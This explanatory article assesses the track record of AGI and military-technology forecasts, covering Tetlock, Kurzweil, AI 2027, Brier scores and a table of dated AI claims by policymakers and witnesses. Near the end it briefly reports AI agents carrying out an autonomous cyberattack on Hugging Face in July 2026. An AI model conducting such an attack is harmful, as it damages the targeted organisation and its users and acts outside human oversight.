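Most of the other bills that members promoted at the two House hearings were about chips and Chinese models. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to verify their location, and the No Adversarial AI Act would keep federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. Witnesses also backed the Remote Access Security Act, which is intended to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through the cloud, and the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers first refusal on chips meant for China. Supporters can defend all four bills without believing any forecast of AGI, which probably makes the bills easier to pass.

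The bills pending in December 2026 will lapse if they have not become law by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to introduce them again in the new Congress. The Pentagon committee's report is due four weeks after the current Congress ends.

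## How accurate have such forecasts been?

Most of the AGI dates that legislators have heard fall between late 2026 and 2029, so it is too early to count how many were right. But researchers have checked older forecasts of military technology and world politics against what happened.

### Military technology and politics

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) graded 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020. The predictions came from five sources dating from 1991 to 2000, including a think-tank report, an Army study and a thriller. Between four and ten senior Army scientists marked each prediction, usually as 0 (not true at all) or 1 (entirely true). A technology counted if anyone in the world had tested a finished version, put it on sale or started using it, even experimentally.

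The average mark was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

An earlier study found a similar gap. According to Open Philanthropy, Richard Albright asked eight experts to judge 100 predictions from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the former RAND strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright suggested that forecasters did better on computers because capabilities were already rising steadily in 1967 and costs were falling. The same is true of AI today, so its capabilities should be easier to predict than those of most technologies.

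The 0.76 overstates the forecasters' skill in some ways. A technology predicted for 2020 counted as a success even if it appeared in 2001. Some predictions were very safe. A book published in 2000 predicted that a drone would carry a laser designator, which marks targets for guided bombs, but the US Air Force had already fitted one to a Predator drone in 1999. Other predictions contradicted each other, such as those about whether aircraft would carry laser weapons, so one side was bound to be right.

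Timing is much harder to predict. Kott and Perconti cite a study that counted a forecast as correct if the technology arrived within 30% of the predicted interval, so a 20-year forecast could be off by up to six years. Only 14% of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead passed, which is worrying for anyone relying on a date for AGI.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 political predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). Experts typically divided ten points among three outcomes to show how likely they thought each was, such as whether a government would lose strength, keep it or gain it at the next election (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). They did poorly compared with simple rules that extrapolated from the past. Tetlock also found that experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who combined several.

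The economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock asked hard questions and offered few answer choices, which made random guessing look good. Collins partly agrees in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, but says experts should at least beat simple extrapolation.

Tetlock later helped run the team that won a forecasting tournament for the American intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. The team's best members became the first superforecasters. Most questions concerned events a month to a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A superforecaster who predicts AGI in 2047 is looking more than 20 times as far ahead, so success in the tournament is only weak evidence that the forecast is good.

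### Kurzweil's record

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) judged 115 of his 147 predictions from the 1990s about 2009 to be entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", or 86% in total. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the book containing those predictions into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to grade them. The volunteers gave much lower marks. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports how another 34 volunteers later graded his predictions for 2019.

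| Predictions for | Graded by | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | A separate volunteer group | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

The remaining predictions were partly correct, by Kurzweil's account, or too unclear for the volunteers to judge.

Kurzweil marked his own predictions generously. He counted his prediction that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery as correct, partly because runners wore iPods on their sleeves. He also argued that his predictions were for decades, not years, so one that came true slightly late was essentially correct. The volunteers may have marked some predictions too harshly, since some of them probably did not know which products were already on sale. But their marks are the better guide because they had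 no reputation at stake.

Even 30% is respectable for predictions this specific. In the 1980s Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. His worst predictions were about virtual reality. He expected phone calls in 2019 to include three-dimensional images that people could mistake for someone in the room.

Kurzweil scored 42% on forecasts about ten years ahead and 24% on forecasts about 20 years ahead. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029, from the same book, was made 30 years ahead. Two results from different groups of volunteers do not establish a trend, but they give no reason to put 86% confidence in 2029. People have used the 86% figure in roughly that way. Luu's *Futurist predictions* quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeating it in an article about the 2029 date.

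### The missile gap

In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capacity to field 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy claimed in his 1960 presidential campaign that the United States was falling behind. By September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and historians usually put the real number at four.

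U.S. intelligence agencies estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, but many politicians treated this as a forecast of how many it would build. Soviet leaders instead decided to wait for a better missile. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and many historians think the resulting American lead was one reason Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962. Politicians could easily make the same mistake with an estimate of when China could build AGI.

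### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually score probabilities with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. An event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that happens therefore scores

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

If the event does not happen, the score is 0.49. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (The original version, which the intelligence tournament used, doubles all these figures for yes-or-no questions.)

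This method can be applied to a survey of 421 people about AI in 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the forecasts score 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Three related questions are too few to show that the forecasters were bad at this, but a government could learn a lot from several hundred such questions.

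Counting hits is less informative than scoring probabilities. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the following year and later grades them publicly. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if the predictions were surprising and poor if they were obvious, but without probabilities, readers can't tell how likely the forecasters thought they were.

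Words like "plausible" also make forecasts hard to score. If a witness calls AGI plausible by a certain date and it does not arrive, the forecast's Brier score is 0.01 if "plausible" meant 10%, but 0.36 if it meant 60%.

### Dated claims about AI

AI researchers have been too optimistic before. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases, starting with the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave the field its name. The conference's organisers thought a group of scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who attended the conference, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years.

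The table lists claims from the recent security debate.

| Claim | Made | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is "five to six years away" (Musk, as Khanna relayed it) | July 2023 | 2028–2029 | Not yet due; no definition |
| AGI is "obviously not five years" away (Mahmoudian) | July 2023 | July 2028 | Not yet due; no definition |
| AGI is plausible in as little as three years (Saunders) | September 2024 | September 2027 | Not yet due; no probability to score |
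| AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | End of 2027 | Behind schedule in 2025, closer in 2026 |
| Powerful AI "could be buildable" (Clark) | June 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet shown in public; "could" is hard to disprove |
| "Truly transformative technology" arrives (Clark) | June 2025 | End of 2026 | Impossible to judge; no definition |
| AI agents do eight-hour tasks (Hammond) | September 2025 | May–November 2026 | Met early at 50% success |
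| Superintelligent AI mathematicians are "plausible" (Hammond) | September 2025 | End of 2025 | Did not happen in time |
| AI is smarter than any human (Musk) | January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Not met so far |

Hammond's claim about mathematicians is the easiest of the AGI-related claims to check, because its deadline has passed and researchers have a good test in FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with answers a computer can check. According to Epoch AI, the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, too low for a superintelligent mathematician. Hammond was not wrong by much, though. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026. Even that score does not establish superintelligence, since mathematicians must also decide which problems are worth solving.

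He also told the House Oversight Committee that AI would be able to prove new theorems while still struggling with tasks people find trivial, and that its abilities would stay uneven for at least several more years. This forecast has held up well so far, as the low scores in SemiAnalysis's November test suggest.

This unevenness also counts against Clark's forecast. Anthropic's definition of powerful AI requires Nobel-level intellect in most disciplines, and no public model has shown that. In his opening statement to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Clark said that powerful AI "could be buildable" by early 2027. This is hard to disprove, because a company might be able to build something it has not built. Later in the hearing he made a firmer claim, that extremely powerful systems were "going to be built" within about 18 months, or by the end of 2026, but he did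 not define "extremely powerful". Anthropic can also blame a late arrival on its own caution, because it delayed training its next model. Clark's forecast would have been better if he had given a probability and said how the date would change if companies slowed down.

Mahmoudian may still be right, but Fox News quoted her as saying "obviously", which implies near certainty. METR's evidence that AI research has sped up makes that confidence look unwise, even if AGI doesn't arrive by July 2028. The same evidence makes Saunders's forecast look better than it did in 2024. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* describes AGI as almost human-level AI, which is less demanding than most definitions, so supporters and critics could easily disagree in September 2027 about whether he was right.

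### How *AI 2027* has done

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its own AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
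| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months between the top American companies |

The 65% is an average across categories, chosen because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%. The result for METR's 80% time horizon also depends on the comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run that fitted the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the originally published curve, which contained an error.

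The coding score was probably an unfair test of the forecast. OpenAI later audited 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, just short of the prediction.

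At 65% of the scenario's pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which moved the jump to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By November the project was again predicting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Lifland and colleagues now estimate a similar measure at 1.7 for Anthropic, so the pace in one year was evidently a poor guide to the pace in the next.

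The error about the head start matters most for security. In the story, one American company is well ahead of its rivals, and the government has to deal mainly with it. If several companies are within two months of each other, a president would find it harder to control the technology by taking over one of them, and any one company would find it harder to slow down alone.

### Forecasters who were too slow

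Cautious forecasters have made large errors too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score on that question is 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

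The institute's newer panel seems to have the same problem. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a strong reason to doubt the panel's slower forecasts for the next few years, but weaker evidence against a 2050 date for AGI. A panellist could underestimate test scores and still be right that the last few desk jobs will be very hard to automate.

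The 421 people in the survey for 2025 did better. They were mostly junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
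| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecast for Cybench, the test most relevant to national security, was 20 points too low. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, so their forecasts were partly about what companies would publish. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected them later. Accuracy in forecasting test scores a year ahead therefore doesn't show whose AGI date is more likely to be right.

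### Does accuracy about capability carry over?

The same survey suggests that forecasters who are accurate about AI's capabilities are less accurate about its effects. Respondents were close on most test scores but predicted only about half the actual revenue and more than three times the actual public concern. The organisers had given them an outdated revenue figure, which explains some of the revenue error. But even if they had started from the correct figure and assumed threefold annual growth, at the high end of their assumptions, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

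In biology, forecasts have erred in both directions. The institute's forecasters predicted that AI would match top virologists on a written test about five years later than it did. But virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would complete laboratory work with AI's help. A committee that heard only about the written test might reasonably have expected a worrying number of novices to succeed in the laboratory.

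In war, a capability's effect also depends on how enemies react. Several of the forecasters Kott and Perconti graded expected armed drones to destroy large numbers of ground targets by 2020. A planner in the 1990s could not have inferred from this that Ukraine would use cheap drones against a much larger Russian army. Kott and Perconti left strategic predictions out of their study, so the 0.76 is not evidence that forecasters can predict who will gain from a technology.

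Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 conflicts between nations would be rare and most fighting would be between nations and small bands of terrorists. This was roughly right, since American troops were fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan that year. He also expected the Pentagon to focus primarily on computer and communications security, which was wrong because its primary focus was those wars. Neither prediction depended much on his estimate of how fast computers would improve.

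*Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard*, a forum post from mid-2026, tries to grade Aschenbrenner's forecasts of AI capability and its effects. It counts his forecast of AGI by 2027 as still open and his forecast of a decisive advantage as pending until the 2030s. It marks as wrong his claim that secret algorithms would give the United States a durable lead, because Chinese models were three to six months behind. That verdict is a little harsh, since Aschenbrenner had warned that China could steal the algorithms unless the laboratories improved their security. But it shows that outsiders can check part of an argument about military dominance years before anyone can check the conclusion.

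Few forecasts of security effects are precise enough to score. The RAND Forecasting Initiative did give a precise forecast, a 1% chance that China would attack or blockade Taiwan by June 2026, and neither happened. Its Brier score is 0.0001, where 0 is perfect, but almost any sensible forecaster would have done nearly as well, and the question had nothing to do with AI.

The British cyber agency's forecast is a better test. It called advanced, fully automated cyberattacks "unlikely" (25–35%) in the period to 2027. In July 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face with no human directing them. If officials decide that the attack was advanced enough to count, a forecast of 30%, the midpoint of the range, would get a Brier score of 0.49. That would not show that the agency had judged badly, because events given a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten.

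Conditional forecasts are harder to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave one figure for cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI advances rapidly and a lower one if it advances slowly. At most one of those conditions will come true, so nobody will be able to check the predicted difference directly.

Forecasters could still predict effects that readers can check later. For example, someone might give a 10% chance that, by the end of 2030, a cyberattack run entirely by AI will cut off power to at least a million American homes for a day. Investigators could count the homes that lost power, though they might disagree about whether a person had been involved in the attack.
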